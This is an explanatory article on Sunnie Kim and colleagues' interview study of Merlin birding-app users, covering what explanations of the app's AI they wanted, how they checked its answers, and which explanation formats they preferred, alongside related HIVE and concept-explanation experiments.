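# Sunnie S. Y. Kim's "Help Me Help the AI" interview study of Merlin users (CHI 2023)

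## Explainable AI before 2022 and how the interviews were done

In the summer of 2022, researchers mostly from Princeton University interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. They asked what the users wanted to know about the app's AI and showed them several kinds of explanation for its answers. Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) reported in *Help Me Help the AI* that the users cared less about technical detail than about practical information that would help them get better answers from the app. The users also preferred explanations that break an answer into parts, such as the beak and the wing. The paper appeared at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, and received an honorable mention for best paper, according to the team's project page, *Explainable AI and Trust in the Real World*.

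Explainable AI (XAI) refers to methods meant to make an AI system's outputs or workings understandable to people. Image classifiers need such methods because a neural network labels a photo "House Wren" by passing thousands of pixel values through millions of parameters, and no step in that calculation is something a person would recognize as a reason for the label.

Most XAI methods are post-hoc: a developer trains the model in the usual way, then applies a second procedure to estimate what drove a given output. A developer can instead build a model that is interpretable by design, which can reach its answer only through steps a person can inspect. Because post-hoc explanations are estimates, they may lack faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did. Interpretable-by-design models avoid this problem, though a person may still misread their steps.

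For images, explanations of a single answer come in four main forms:

- A heatmap explanation is a coloured overlay marking the image regions that mattered most to the model's output. Grad-CAM, a popular technique, produces one for a finished model; BagNet is a classifier that adds up the evidence in its own heatmaps to choose an answer.
- An example explanation consists of training photos that the model treats as most similar to the user's photo.
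- A concept explanation is a list of named features, such as "long beak", with weights that add up to a score for the answer. Some models compute the features first and the species second, while other methods fit the list to a finished model.
- A prototype explanation consists of boxes on the user's photo, each matched to a similar part of a training photo. A model called ProtoPNet sums weighted similarity scores to pick the species; another, ProtoTree, checks for one prototype at a time and follows a branching tree down to an answer.

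Kim and her co-authors group concept and prototype explanations together as "part-based".

### Who the explanations were for

By the time of the interviews, researchers were publishing hundreds of XAI papers a year, and most of that work started from the algorithm. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, objected that this work often relied on researchers' intuition about what a good explanation looks like. Their example is a model that predicts flu and explains the prediction by listing the symptoms with the largest weights, sneezing and headache. A doctor would probably learn little from that. Kim and colleagues make the same complaint about computer vision, where producing any readable explanation is so hard that methods tend to reflect "what XAI researchers can do rather than what AI end-users might need".

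Human-centred XAI research starts from the needs and circumstances of the people who receive explanations. The field was growing by 2022, but much of it dealt with developers and other people who make AI products for a living. This focus made sense because developers were the main users of XAI methods, which they used to inspect their own systems. End users, who use AI products but neither build nor study them, may need something quite different.

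A few researchers had studied end users, nearly always in medicine. Kim and colleagues describe one study that put clinicians in hypothetical scenarios with models that assess health risks, and two in which medical staff tried prototypes, one to assist with cancer diagnosis and one to retrieve similar medical images. Of the systems studied, hospital staff used only Sepsis Watch in practice, to predict which patients would develop sepsis. Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, the latter a co-author of the Merlin study, documented what physicians asked the nurses who monitored it, but did not examine whether any XAI method could have answered those questions. None of these studies looked at an app that people use for everyday purposes.

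"Help Me Help the AI" took one instrument from this literature, the XAI Question Bank. Liao and colleagues built it on the premise that an explanation answers a question, so a list of questions can represent a user's needs. They sorted existing XAI methods by the form of explanation a user would see and wrote down the questions each form could answer. They then added descriptive questions about training data, output and performance. The bank has nine categories: data, output, performance, how the model works overall, why it gave this answer, why it didn't give another, what it would do if the input were different, "how to be that" (what would have to change to get a different answer) and "how to still be this" (how much could change with the answer staying the same).

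Liao and colleagues then showed the questions on virtual cards to 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM and asked which ones their users raised. The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fit the nine categories. They set aside 22 of the other 46 as too specific to one product and grouped the rest into five more kinds of question.

The IBM designers also reported something close to the later Merlin finding that people want explanations so they can help the AI. Users of one medical product wanted to know how the AI extracted information from clinic notes so that they could write their notes differently, and several designers saw explanations as part of a feedback loop for improving the AI. The idea had therefore appeared by 2020, but only in designers' accounts of their users.

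Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) then turned the question bank into a design procedure in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, with a guide that matches each type of question to XAI techniques that can answer it. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) reports only a few papers that used the bank to study user needs empirically, including the Merlin study.

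### What HIVE had already found

Three of the Merlin study's researchers, Kim, Ruth Fong and Olga Russakovsky, had already worked on an experiment with discouraging results before the interviews. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people tell a classifier's right answers from its wrong ones. It consisted of 19 studies with 50 participants each, 950 in all, recruited through the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk.

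Most of the studies used Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), a set of labelled photos of 200 bird species that researchers often use to test explanation methods. Birds were suitable because few crowdworkers can name the species. The team also hid the species names, so participants had to rely mostly on the explanations.

In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction at a time with its explanation and rated on a four-point scale how confident they were that it was right. With heatmaps, for instance, each person saw ten images, five of which the model had got wrong. In the distinction task, participants saw four candidate predictions for the same photo, each with its explanation, and had to pick the correct one, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

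| Method (on CUB) | Correct predictions judged correct | Incorrect predictions judged correct | Right option picked, model correct | Right option picked, model incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM (heatmap) | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet (heatmap) | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet (prototype) | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | not tested |
| ProtoTree (prototype) | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | not tested |

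Participants who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps accepted as correct 72.4% of the correct predictions, but also 67.2% of the incorrect ones. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, though I would be careful about the cause.

The experiment had no group that judged predictions without explanations. Such a group would have had nothing to judge by, since the names were hidden. The figures therefore can't show how much of the agreement came from the explanations and how much from a general tendency to say yes.

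The distinction task gives firmer evidence. People with Grad-CAM heatmaps found the correct option 71.2% of the time when the model was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, which is about as good as guessing. The heatmaps offered almost no help when the model was wrong, which is when users need it most.

HIVE also compared participants' similarity ratings with prototype models' similarity scores, because a prototype explanation works only if the user agrees that the matched patches look alike. The correlation was 0.06 for ProtoTree. For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations in the two tasks were −0.25 (p = 0.49) and −0.52 (p = 0.12), neither of them significant. Those p-values are consistent with a calculation over only ten data points, too few to rule out a moderate relationship, so the ProtoTree result is stronger evidence of a mismatch.

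*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) raises several objections to this part of the design. People differ widely when they have to put fine-grained numbers on a vague notion like similarity. HIVE's display also hid the model's activation values and grouped prototypes by class, which is not how many such models process a photo. Kim (2025) explains in her dissertation, *Advancing Responsible AI with Human-Centered Evaluation*, that the team deliberately hid the values to learn what participants themselves would rate as similar. The objection about noisy ratings is harder to answer, because noise pushes any correlation towards zero.

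Participants still liked having explanations, though this preference did not match their performance on the tasks. To switch to a model without explanations, they said they would need it to be on average 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones such as autonomous driving. Kim and colleagues acknowledged that having crowdworkers judge hidden labels was far from real use. They wrote that an ideal evaluation would involve domain experts or the end users of a real application, and gave the example of bird experts choosing between explanation methods.

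### Why Merlin

Merlin, a birding app from Cornell, has Photo ID and Sound ID features. The user uploads a photo or a recording, optionally with the place and season, and gets a list of the best-matching birds with sample photos and sounds. At the time, Merlin had over a million downloads. Most other birding apps were digital field guides without AI.

Merlin gave Kim and colleagues real users, from novices to ornithologists, in an everyday setting. XAI researchers had also already done much of their testing in this domain. They had demonstrated all four forms of explanation on bird photos, many of them from CUB, so a birder's complaint about a heatmap would apply directly to existing methods. However, the team had no connection to Merlin's developers and no access to its models, so the explanations the team showed were mock-ups meant to present a format, not to report how Merlin really works.

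Identifying thousands of species is also a skill that most people lack, unlike recognising a face. *Humans, AI, and Context* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2023), a second paper from the same interviews, on trust, describes Merlin as an expert application with generally low stakes. Mistakes can still have consequences. Audubon's *Merlin Is Magical, but It Still Makes Mistakes* describes how users who relied on Sound ID alone sent questionable sightings to eBird, a database that scientists and conservationists use, and left its reviewers to sort them out.

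### The 20 participants

The team posted a screening survey on a birding server on Discord, a Slack group called AI for Conservation, several Slack workspaces at their own institution, and Twitter, where they also wrote to accounts that had mentioned Merlin. From the replies they picked people to cover as wide a range as possible of knowledge about birds and about AI:

| | Low AI knowledge | Medium AI knowledge | High AI knowledge |
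|---|---|---|---|
| Low bird knowledge | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Medium bird knowledge | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| High bird knowledge | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Participants with low bird knowledge ranged from knowing nothing about birds to having recently started birding, while those with high knowledge had been birding for more than a few years or did bird-related work. Participants with low AI knowledge had at most heard of a few AI concepts, and two of them did not know that Merlin uses AI. The medium group knew the basics or had taken a course, and the high group used, studied or worked with AI daily.

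No cell holds more than three people, and one holds only one, so any contrast between, for example, expert birders with and without AI training rests on a few people. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the subgroups are small, that findings from one app may not carry over to others, and that they could not interview Merlin's developers, whose needs might differ. All 20 participants were active users, 19 of them at least once a week, so the study also leaves out anyone who had tried Merlin and given up on it.

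### The interviews and their analysis

The researchers wanted to know what end users of a real AI application need explained, how they intend to use explanations, and how they perceive existing forms of explanation. They held the interviews over Zoom in July and August 2022. Each lasted about an hour, and participants received a $30 gift card or a donation of their choice to a bird conservation organisation.

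The first part covered context: what the person knew about birds and AI, when and why they used Merlin, and what they stood to lose when it was wrong. The second part covered needs. Interviewers asked open questions, such as what the participant had wondered about when Merlin last behaved unexpectedly, before handing over a survey adapted from the Question Bank. The survey kept the bank's nine categories and added a tenth, transparency, about how other people use the app and whether experts helped to develop it. For every question, participants could tick that they knew the answer, were curious to know more, or both. Interviewers then asked how far they would go out of their way to find out, which was a useful check because ticking a box takes little effort.

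In the third part, participants saw three real results from Photo ID. Merlin had correctly identified an Evening Grosbeak, mistaken a Marsh Wren for a House Wren (an error that experienced birders also make), and labelled an airplane a Ruby-throated Hummingbird. For each result, the interviewer showed all four forms of explanation in random order and asked what the participant liked, disliked and would do with them. The questions about needs came earlier, so the mock-ups did not influence those answers. The hour-long interview also had to cover trust, and one participant ran out of time for the survey, so its results cover 19 people.

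Two authors read five of the interview transcripts and drafted a codebook, a list of labels for what participants expressed, such as a wish to learn how to take better pictures for the AI. The whole team then revised it over several meetings and grouped the labels into broader themes, and one author applied the final version to all 20 interviews. One of the themes is "collaboration", the paper's central term, which the study uses to mean that the user helps the AI to be more accurate and gets better answers in return. Kim and colleagues chose the word because it best fitted what they were hearing, though they had not set out to study collaboration.

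Kim and her co-authors chose not to calculate inter-rater reliability, a measure many researchers use to check how often two people agree when they label the same interviews independently. They cite an argument by McDonald and colleagues that the calculation is a poor fit for interpretive research. They add that their codebook was already a collective, agreed reading, so comparing individuals' choices afterwards would bring little rigour. This is a reasonable defence of the themes, which the whole team debated, but a weaker defence of the counts of how many participants said a given thing, because those depend on one author's final pass through the transcripts.

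## What users wanted to know and what they would do with explanations

By their survey answers, the participants wanted to know almost everything about Merlin's AI. The survey listed 30 questions in its ten categories. For every one of them, at least 15 of the 19 people who filled it in ticked that they knew the answer, were curious to know more, or both. "Knowing" was a loose standard: where users had no way to find the exact answer, a good idea of it was enough. Kim gives the full results in her dissertation, including these:

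| Question (reworded) | Knew the answer | Curious to know more |
|---|---|---|
| Who collected the data? | 5 | 17 |
| How large is the data? | 2 | 17 |
| How did they collect it? | 1 | 16 |
| When does Photo ID return one bird, and when several? | 4 | 15 |
| Which features does the app consider? | 4 | 15 |
| How should this photo change to get a different answer? | 5 | 12 |
| When is the app likely to be wrong? | 9 | 11 |
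| Why did this photo get this answer? | 12 | 7 |

Kim points out that Merlin's developers could answer the first four questions by publishing more documentation. Of the five questions users were most curious about, only the one about features calls for the kind of explanation that XAI researchers build.

Twelve people said they already knew why Merlin gave a particular answer for a photo, which Kim takes as a sign that participants found its output understandable. But only four said they knew which features the app considers, so at least eight thought they could explain an identification without knowing which features it was based on. They were probably thinking of a birder's reasons. Someone can recognise an Evening Grosbeak by its distinctive colour and beak without knowing how the model identified it.

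### How far the curiosity went

When the interviewers asked how much effort participants would make to get these answers, ten indicated that they wouldn't make much. "I wouldn't go tremendously out of my way to find the answer", said P12 (the study numbers its participants P1 to P20). P5 would have loved to ask if the chance came up but wouldn't have contacted Cornell. Several others would have read some documentation if it was easy to find. P7 preferred the AI to stay a black box, so as not to "ruin the mystique".

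Six people were more eager. P11, P18 and P19 probably build AI systems in their own work; two of them were ready to write to Merlin's developers, and P19 wanted to get some data and experiment with it. P1, P4 and P8 knew less about AI but were exceptionally interested in birds. They wondered how the AI handles mockingbirds, which imitate other species, and the small brown birds that experienced birders find hard to tell apart.

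Kim and colleagues conclude that only people with a lot of AI knowledge or a strong interest in birds would make an effort to learn about the system. The interviews fit this conclusion loosely. P1 appears both among the eager participants and among the ten who wouldn't make much effort to learn. P8 was curious about difficult birds but had little interest in how the AI judges a particular photo, and said such questions would never have come to mind. Two of the five participants with high AI knowledge were among the ten.

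The interview also seems to have created some of the curiosity. P9, P12 and P16 became more interested as it went on, and their answers suggested that they had hardly thought about the AI while birding. The survey is therefore better for ranking which questions interest people than for measuring how much they care.

### What they asked for before seeing any explanation

Participants were much more definite when they talked about using the app. Six wanted a general understanding of what the AI does well and badly. P1 expected this to show which identifications were reliable and how to give Merlin better photos and recordings.

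The other five had already tested the AI's limits. Four of them had tried to fool Merlin with sounds that didn't come from birds, such as other animals or people doing bird impressions. P4 and P20 altered their input, for instance by clipping a recording or removing the location, to see how the answer changed. Removing the location is a good test because it shows how much of an answer depends on the sound.

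Eight participants asked to see the AI's confidence. P2 wanted a percentage, saying "I just don't have a gauge of how correct it is." P7 would have settled for tentative wording or a broader answer, such as some kind of wren.

Merlin puts a red or orange symbol next to some birds' names, which a user could mistake for a confidence display. The Cornell Lab of Ornithology, which makes the app, explains on its help page that the symbols mark birds that are rare or uncommon at that place and date, based on eBird sightings. They don't show how well the photo or recording matched, so a wrong answer can appear without a symbol if the wrong bird is common.

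Four participants wanted more detailed output so that they could check it. When several birds sing at once, users can't easily tell which sound Merlin has matched to which species, so P10 wanted the app to highlight the relevant part of the recording. P2, P11 and P12 wanted it to name the type of sound as well as the species, because one species may have several songs and calls, including alarm calls and the calls of young birds, and a user who wants to confirm an answer has to search through them all.

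Most of these requests are for better output, and Cornell could meet several of them without any of the four forms of explanation. The requests came before the mock-ups were shown, but after the interviewers had asked how participants knew whether Merlin was right and whether it worked better on some birds or inputs than on others. Those questions may have prompted the requests by getting participants to think about reliability.

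Kim and colleagues report that all 20 participants expressed a need for practically useful information, although they name only 15, including P7, under these particular requests. Each request came from fewer than half of the group.

### How users already checked Merlin's answers

Participants wanted this information partly because they were already checking what Merlin told them. In their companion paper on trust, Kim and colleagues distinguish between trusting the app in general and accepting a particular answer. Most participants trusted the app but didn't accept every identification. They thought it was right nine or ten times out of ten, and Cornell's reputation strongly influenced their trust. P14 advised anyone who wanted to learn about a bird to "go straight to Cornell".

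Some checks took only a moment's thought. P6 would believe Merlin about a common bird, and perhaps about an uncommon one, but not about a "super rare" one. P1 considered how hard the bird was to identify and was more sceptical when it might be a little brown one.

P1's rule assumes the AI has trouble with the same birds people do. Kim and colleagues note that image models often make different mistakes from people, though they couldn't check whether Merlin generally does. The airplane that Merlin labelled a hummingbird shows how the rule can fail, since no birder would have found that photo difficult.

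Other checks took more work. P10 went back to the app's reference photos and compared field marks, such as the shape of the bill. P20 played the reference recordings until one matched the sound exactly. After a Sound ID result, P10 and P18 tried to see the bird for themselves. P4 found the names of local birders on eBird checklists, tracked them down on Facebook or LinkedIn and messaged them. P3, P4, P15 and P18 considered confirmation essential and disregarded answers they couldn't verify.

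Three beginners, P11, P12 and P13, said they couldn't judge Merlin's answers. P11 said, "As far as I know, it's been perfect", but admitted not knowing enough to notice a mistake. P12 assumed that an app with so many users must be fairly accurate. P11 and P13 have high AI knowledge, but that didn't help them, because recognising a misidentified bird requires knowledge of birds.

Even beginners can check a photo against the reference photos or ask a better birder, but an expert knows which marks to compare. P13 pointed out that when Merlin misidentifies a bird that is out of sight, a beginner has no way to know. A beginner's experience of the app is therefore poor evidence of its accuracy.

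Participants were also more cautious when a mistake would have worse consequences. The interviewers asked participants whether they would recommend Merlin to a vet who couldn't identify a sick bird. P15 thought it couldn't hurt to try, while P6 doubted that Cornell had trained the AI on sick birds and could imagine it "doing something crazy". On an imaginary game show with money at stake, P1 and P4 would have picked Merlin if time was short. Otherwise, P1 would have used a good field guide and P4 would have asked on Discord.

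No participant described deciding not to open the app in ordinary use. The app is free, and users can ignore an answer they doubt.

### Four uses for an explanation

The interviewers introduced each mock-up and asked participants how they would use it. Participants named four main uses, and the one best known in XAI research was only the second most common.

Seven participants would use explanations to **decide when to trust the AI's answer**, which was the best-known use. P18 gave the example of a concept explanation that lists a long beak when the bird in the photo doesn't have one. The AI got the beak wrong, so the user has reason to doubt its species identification as well.

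The seven included P11 and P13, who couldn't check Merlin's answers themselves. A beginner can see whether a beak is long, but this check catches only obvious errors. A Marsh Wren has a white eyebrow that a House Wren lacks, and a beginner who doesn't know that won't notice when an explanation leaves the eyebrow out. The HIVE experiment had already given reason to doubt this use of explanations, because people who saw heatmaps often accepted wrong predictions.

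Kim and colleagues found that 14 participants wanted explanations to help them learn to identify birds unaided. They saw the AI as a teacher that could show them which features it had used, so that they could look for those features themselves next time. P1 thought this would make birding more accessible because anyone can download an app, whereas birders usually learn from mentors in the field, and finding a mentor depends on privilege and on knowing the right people.

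Participants knew that the AI might use different features than an expert would, but this didn't worry them much. P1 even hoped the AI might draw attention to features that people had overlooked. That hope is optimistic, because a model can get the right answer from something useless in the field, such as the photo's background, and an unfaithful explanation could teach users a feature that the model never used.

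Kim and colleagues add that experienced birders also valued the lessons. They cite P16, whom their participant table lists as a beginner, but the claim still holds because four of the seven people with high bird knowledge are among the 14.

The authors suspect that whether people use explanations to learn a task depends on the kind of app. Users of a face-recognition app, for instance, can already recognize faces, so they have little to learn from its explanations.

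**Supplying better photos or recordings (4 participants).** P1, P7, P9 and P20 wanted feedback that would help them supply better photos or recordings. When Merlin got a photo wrong, P20 wanted to know "What would I have to do to change this photo" so that the AI would understand it better. P9 judged explanations by whether they would make anyone take a different photo.

These users were already helping the app. P9 pointed the microphone towards the bird and made sure that the recording was long enough. P1 had a whole routine for Photo ID:

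1. Leave out any photo that is blurry or in which something blocks the view of the bird.
2. Choose a shot from the side that shows the bird's outline, because in P1's experience Merlin works much better with these.
3. Check that the lighting is acceptable.
4. If the photo is too dark or flat, raise the brightness or contrast before uploading it.

P1 had learned from experience that without real contrast "it's much harder to get credible results". P1 can't easily tell how much each step contributes, because a photo that has been through the routine differs from a rejected one in several ways at once. An explanation could help if it showed what result a different photo would have produced. In the survey, twelve people had ticked that they were curious about almost exactly this. But the mock-ups explained only the answer Merlin had given, so a user would have had to guess what to change.

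Three participants (P13, P18 and P19), all with high AI knowledge, saw explanations as a way to give feedback to developers. P13 noticed that a prototype explanation might put a box around part of a tree. A user could tap the box and report that it was "not a part of the bird", someone at Cornell could review the correction, and the developers would get better-labelled photos for training. P18 similarly suggested letting users correct the AI's choice of similar birds in example-based explanations. P18 was already signing up for test versions of Merlin and, when asked what they would like to know about the app, first answered "How I can contribute more".

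P19 reasoned that if explanations make people better birders, they will submit more reliable sightings, which developers can use to improve Merlin. That improvement depends on Cornell collecting and using users' corrections.

### Usability and collaboration

Kim and colleagues were most surprised by how much users wanted to improve their collaboration with the AI. They distinguish explanations that support this collaboration, which help users make the AI more accurate, from explanations that improve usability, which help users make better or faster decisions about an answer the AI has already given.

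For the Marsh Wren that Merlin called a House Wren, usability would mean that an explanation leads the user to notice the white eyebrow and reject the answer. Collaboration would mean that it leads the user to upload a photo in which the eyebrow is easier to see, and Merlin then gets the bird right.

The authors point to VizWiz as a model for collaboration. It let blind people photograph their surroundings and ask remote workers questions about them, such as which can held the tomato soup. The photos were often blurred, tilted or badly framed, so the developers added a program that prompted users about lighting, centring and distance, which helped them take photos the workers could use.

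The comparison supports giving users feedback they can act on, but it weakens the case for explanations. VizWiz gave users advice on taking a better picture without explaining anyone's answer. Merlin could do the same for a blurry or badly lit photo. P20 wanted to "adjust human behavior to get the right answer out of the robot", which doesn't require an explanation of how the robot works. Explanations would be more useful for problems that are specific to the AI and that general photography advice wouldn't reveal.

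Four of the 20 participants wanted to use explanations in the way the paper's title, "Help Me Help the AI", describes. The count rises to seven if it includes the three who wanted to give feedback to developers. All 20 wanted practically useful information, a broader category that includes confidence scores and other information that helps a user judge an answer without making the AI more accurate.

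These counts can't be used to estimate how common a view is among Merlin's users. The researchers chose participants for variety, and a quarter of them had high AI knowledge, which is surely a larger share than among the app's users in general. The counts also cover only people who raised an idea in conversation, so the other 16 participants didn't necessarily reject the idea of supplying better photos, and some might have agreed at once if an interviewer had suggested it. The interviews are good evidence that these uses exist and of the reasons behind them, but finding out how many people share them would take a much larger survey.

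People in other fields also want information they can act on. For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about imaginary AI systems that recommended drug doses or placed students in computer science courses. They identified 12 categories of information and 60 actions that participants would take using that information, such as calling a pharmacist or talking to another teacher.

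Mansi and colleagues also count changes of mind as actions. One doctor wanted to see which variables the model had used, struggled to say what they would do with the list, and decided they would trust the application more. This would benefit a patient only if the extra trust were justified.

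## Which explanations users preferred and what the authors recommended

Participants described these uses while looking at mock-ups, so their answers depend partly on what the team chose to show them. In an appendix to her dissertation, Kim describes how the team picked the photos and made each explanation.

### The photos and the mock-ups

The team chose an Evening Grosbeak, which is easy to recognise, to show a correct identification. They chose a Marsh Wren, which is hard to recognise, to show a mistake that birders also make, and an airplane, which is roughly bird-shaped, to show a mistake that no person would make.

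They tried several photos of each in Photo ID and kept the ones that gave the results they needed, such as a Marsh Wren that Merlin called a House Wren. The selection therefore doesn't show how often Merlin makes such mistakes. Kim suspects that the app has no "not a bird" option and has to name a species whatever the photo shows.

The explanations came from different places:

| Form | What participants saw | How the team made it |
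|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Red regions on the photo | Trained a classifier on CUB (81.0% accuracy on 200 species) and ran Grad-CAM on it |
| Example | Three photos of the species Merlin had named | Looked through CUB and the internet for photos similar to the input |
| Concept | A short list of features with weights and a final score | Picked features from CUB's list, chose the weights by hand and calculated the score |
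| Prototype | Boxes on the photo, each with a matching part of another photo and a similarity score | Picked the parts, the matches and the scores by hand |

The weights in a concept explanation are positive for features that suggest a species and negative for features that count against it. Only features present in the photo contribute to the score, and the mock-ups crossed out the others. Here is an invented example for the Marsh Wren photo, in which the model has failed to find the white eyebrow:

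| Feature | Found by the model? | Weight for House Wren | Weight for Marsh Wren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown back | Yes | +1.8 | +1.5 |
| Thin beak | Yes | +0.9 | +0.8 |
| White eyebrow | No | −1.4 | +1.6 |
| **Score** | | **2.7** | **2.3** |

House Wren scores 2.7 and Marsh Wren 2.3, so the model picks House Wren. If it had detected the white eyebrow, House Wren would have dropped to 1.3 and Marsh Wren would have risen to 3.9. A user who sees "white eyebrow" crossed out, but can see the eyebrow in the photo, can tell that the model got the bird wrong because it missed the eyebrow.

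### What participants thought of each form

Participants disagreed most about heatmaps. P15 called them "fun", and P9 said a heatmap "hits you right away", but P14 said "I hate those things" and P20 felt they belonged in a weather report. Ten participants found them too coarse. "It's just highlighting the bird" was a common remark, and people would have preferred heatmaps that highlighted a few field marks.

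P9, P11 and P17 thought the heatmap format itself was the problem, because it shows which regions mattered but not why. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026) similarly criticises heatmaps for showing where a model attends but not what it recognises there.

P19 thought the heatmap of the Marsh Wren explained Merlin's mistake, because it didn't highlight the areas that distinguish one wren from another, such as the eyebrow. But the heatmap came from the team's own classifier, so it couldn't show why Merlin was wrong. P19 knew it was a mock-up and was probably judging the format. Even so, the remark shows how easily someone can find a plausible reason for a model's mistake in a heatmap that has nothing to do with that model.

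Participants agreed that example explanations were easy to understand, but eight found them uninformative. Four people thought the examples added little to the sample photos Merlin already shows. P8 said "This kind of tells you nothing", because similar photos don't show which features the AI used. Four others liked being able to compare the photos themselves before trusting an answer. P19 worried that this would "open the door for user error" when species differ only subtly.

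Most participants liked concept explanations. P3 said, "This is what a person looks for basically when they're identifying a bird." P11 liked being able to check an answer one feature at a time.

Four participants found terms such as "long beak" and "white body" too general, and P4 suggested birders' terms such as "rump" and "wingbars". Seven wanted clearer numbers. P6 asked, "Like is 1.7 good?" Three welcomed the final score as a sign of the AI's confidence, but that reading is risky because the score is a sum of weights with no fixed scale. Users can't tell from a score of 2.7 how likely the answer is to be right.

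Fourteen of the 20 participants liked prototype explanations best. Unlike concept explanations, they show where each part is on the user's own photo. P4 liked that they avoid "the whole language issue". The complaints were mostly minor. Five people found the display cluttered or hard to see, and three found some of the boxes ambiguous. Three found parts such as the feet uninteresting. P1 pointed out that feet rarely distinguish one species from another. Only P20 thought prototypes would help them supply better photos.

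Kim and colleagues report that people with low AI knowledge found concept explanations overwhelming because of the numbers, while those with high AI knowledge found all four forms intuitive and sometimes wanted more technical detail. The interviews support this only loosely. Of the four people who found concept explanations overwhelming, P5, P16 and P20 have low AI knowledge, but P13 has high AI knowledge. P6, who also has high AI knowledge, asked whether 1.7 was good, which suggests that AI expertise doesn't help much with a number that has no stated range.

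### Whether the comparison was fair

Kim and colleagues generated the heatmaps with a working method, but they picked the contents of the concept and prototype explanations by hand and simplified them. This may have favoured those part-based explanations. The researchers disclose how they made the mock-ups but don't list this among the study's limitations, so the possible bias is an inference from their appendix.

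Participants who complained that a heatmap only highlighted the bird were criticising actual Grad-CAM output. P4 praised the "very clear match" between the photo and the prototypes, but that match was clear because a person had chosen it.

Working prototype models produce messier explanations. ProtoPNet explains a single answer with ten prototypes, along with source photos, heatmaps, similarity scores and weights. It also measures similarity in its own numerical representation of the photos, so two patches it rates as similar can look quite different to a person. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* gives an example of such a pair. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of these models, adds that a similarity score doesn't show whether the colour or the shape matched.

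This is even harder with birds. In a small user study in *ProDG* (2026), people chose which of two sets of AI-generated prototypes fitted a photo, and they were less accurate with CUB birds than with photos from ImageNet, a more general collection. *ProDG* attributes the difference to how alike the bird species look.

Working concept explanations have a similar problem. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compared how well a model can learn to detect CUB's features with how well it can learn the species. The median score was 2.3% for features and 65.9% for species, where 100% is perfect. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the features were tested with a simple classifier built on general-purpose image data, while the species scores came from the model being explained. Still, a working concept explanation would probably get many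 more features wrong than the mock-ups did.

The order of the interview may also have influenced which explanations participants preferred. Before showing any mock-ups, interviewers asked participants how they would explain their own identification of the same three photos. A birder would naturally answer by listing field marks, and may then have judged the mock-ups by how closely they resembled that answer.

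The preference is still real. The main reason people gave was that part-based explanations resemble the way birders think and teach, which is true of the format whatever a particular explanation says. *Teaching You, Constructing Me*, a 2021 master's thesis from Delft, offers some independent support. It compared three types of bird explanation, and users preferred descriptions of a bird's characteristics and contrasts between species. The Merlin study did not include a contrast between species, though one might have worked well for the two wrens. The interviews are good evidence that birders like the part-based format, but they don't show that birders would prefer ProtoPNet's actual output to Grad-CAM's.

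### How many concepts people can handle

The lists of concepts in the mock-ups were short, but real ones can be very long. Ramaswamy and colleagues give an example that explains a model's "bedroom" label with 37 concepts, including bed (+4.2), coffee table (−1.5) and, oddly, sky (+1.3). Some methods choose from more than a thousand concepts.

The team ran a follow-up to HIVE with 125 crowdworkers to find out how many concepts people can use. Each participant saw ten photos and ticked the concepts present in each one. The interface added up the scores for four possible labels, and the participant guessed which label the model had chosen. One group saw example photos instead of concepts.

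| Explanation | Share of present concepts recognised | Median time per photo | Accuracy at predicting the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| 10 example photos | not applicable | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The team used only photos for which ticking the right concepts would lead to the model's answer, so someone who recognised every concept would have scored 100%. Participants scored more than a third lower than that because they made errors in recognising the concepts.

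The team also asked participants how many concepts they would want, given that longer lists account for more of the model's answers. Most (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that 32 should be the upper limit. Their performance figures support a lower limit, since using 32 concepts instead of 8 took far more time and did not improve accuracy.

Example photos helped participants guess the model's answer almost as well as concepts did, and in less time. This is consistent with Merlin users having called examples uninformative, because guessing a model's answer is a different task from learning field marks. The gap of about five percentage points is also small compared with the variation between participants, whose scores had standard deviations of 22 to 30 points.

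### What worried participants

Some participants asked whether the explanations would be faithful to how Merlin works. P6 said example explanations would feel like "cheating interpretability" unless Merlin really identified birds by grouping similar photos. P6 and P10 also wanted to know whether the AI recognises the features in a concept explanation first and then the species, or whether a separate program lists the features afterwards, since a user can't tell from the list. Kim and colleagues admit that explaining what an explanation shows may be more complicated than the explanation itself.

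Ramaswamy and colleagues give a reason to take this worry seriously. Post-hoc concept methods run the finished model on a second set of photos that people have labelled with concepts, and a different set can produce a different explanation. For the same model, the top concepts for a hockey arena were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with one set, but "plaything" and "road" with another. According to *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, simplifying an explanation to make it easier to read inevitably makes it less faithful to the model.

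P19 and P20 worried that convincing explanations could lead users to believe wrong answers. If Merlin calls a Marsh Wren a House Wren and puts boxes around its tail and wings, a beginner may learn to identify the bird incorrectly. P20 called this "detrimental" to people trying to learn. P19 thought users might "double down on the incorrect identification" and, if the AI relied on them to enter or check data, pass the error back to it.

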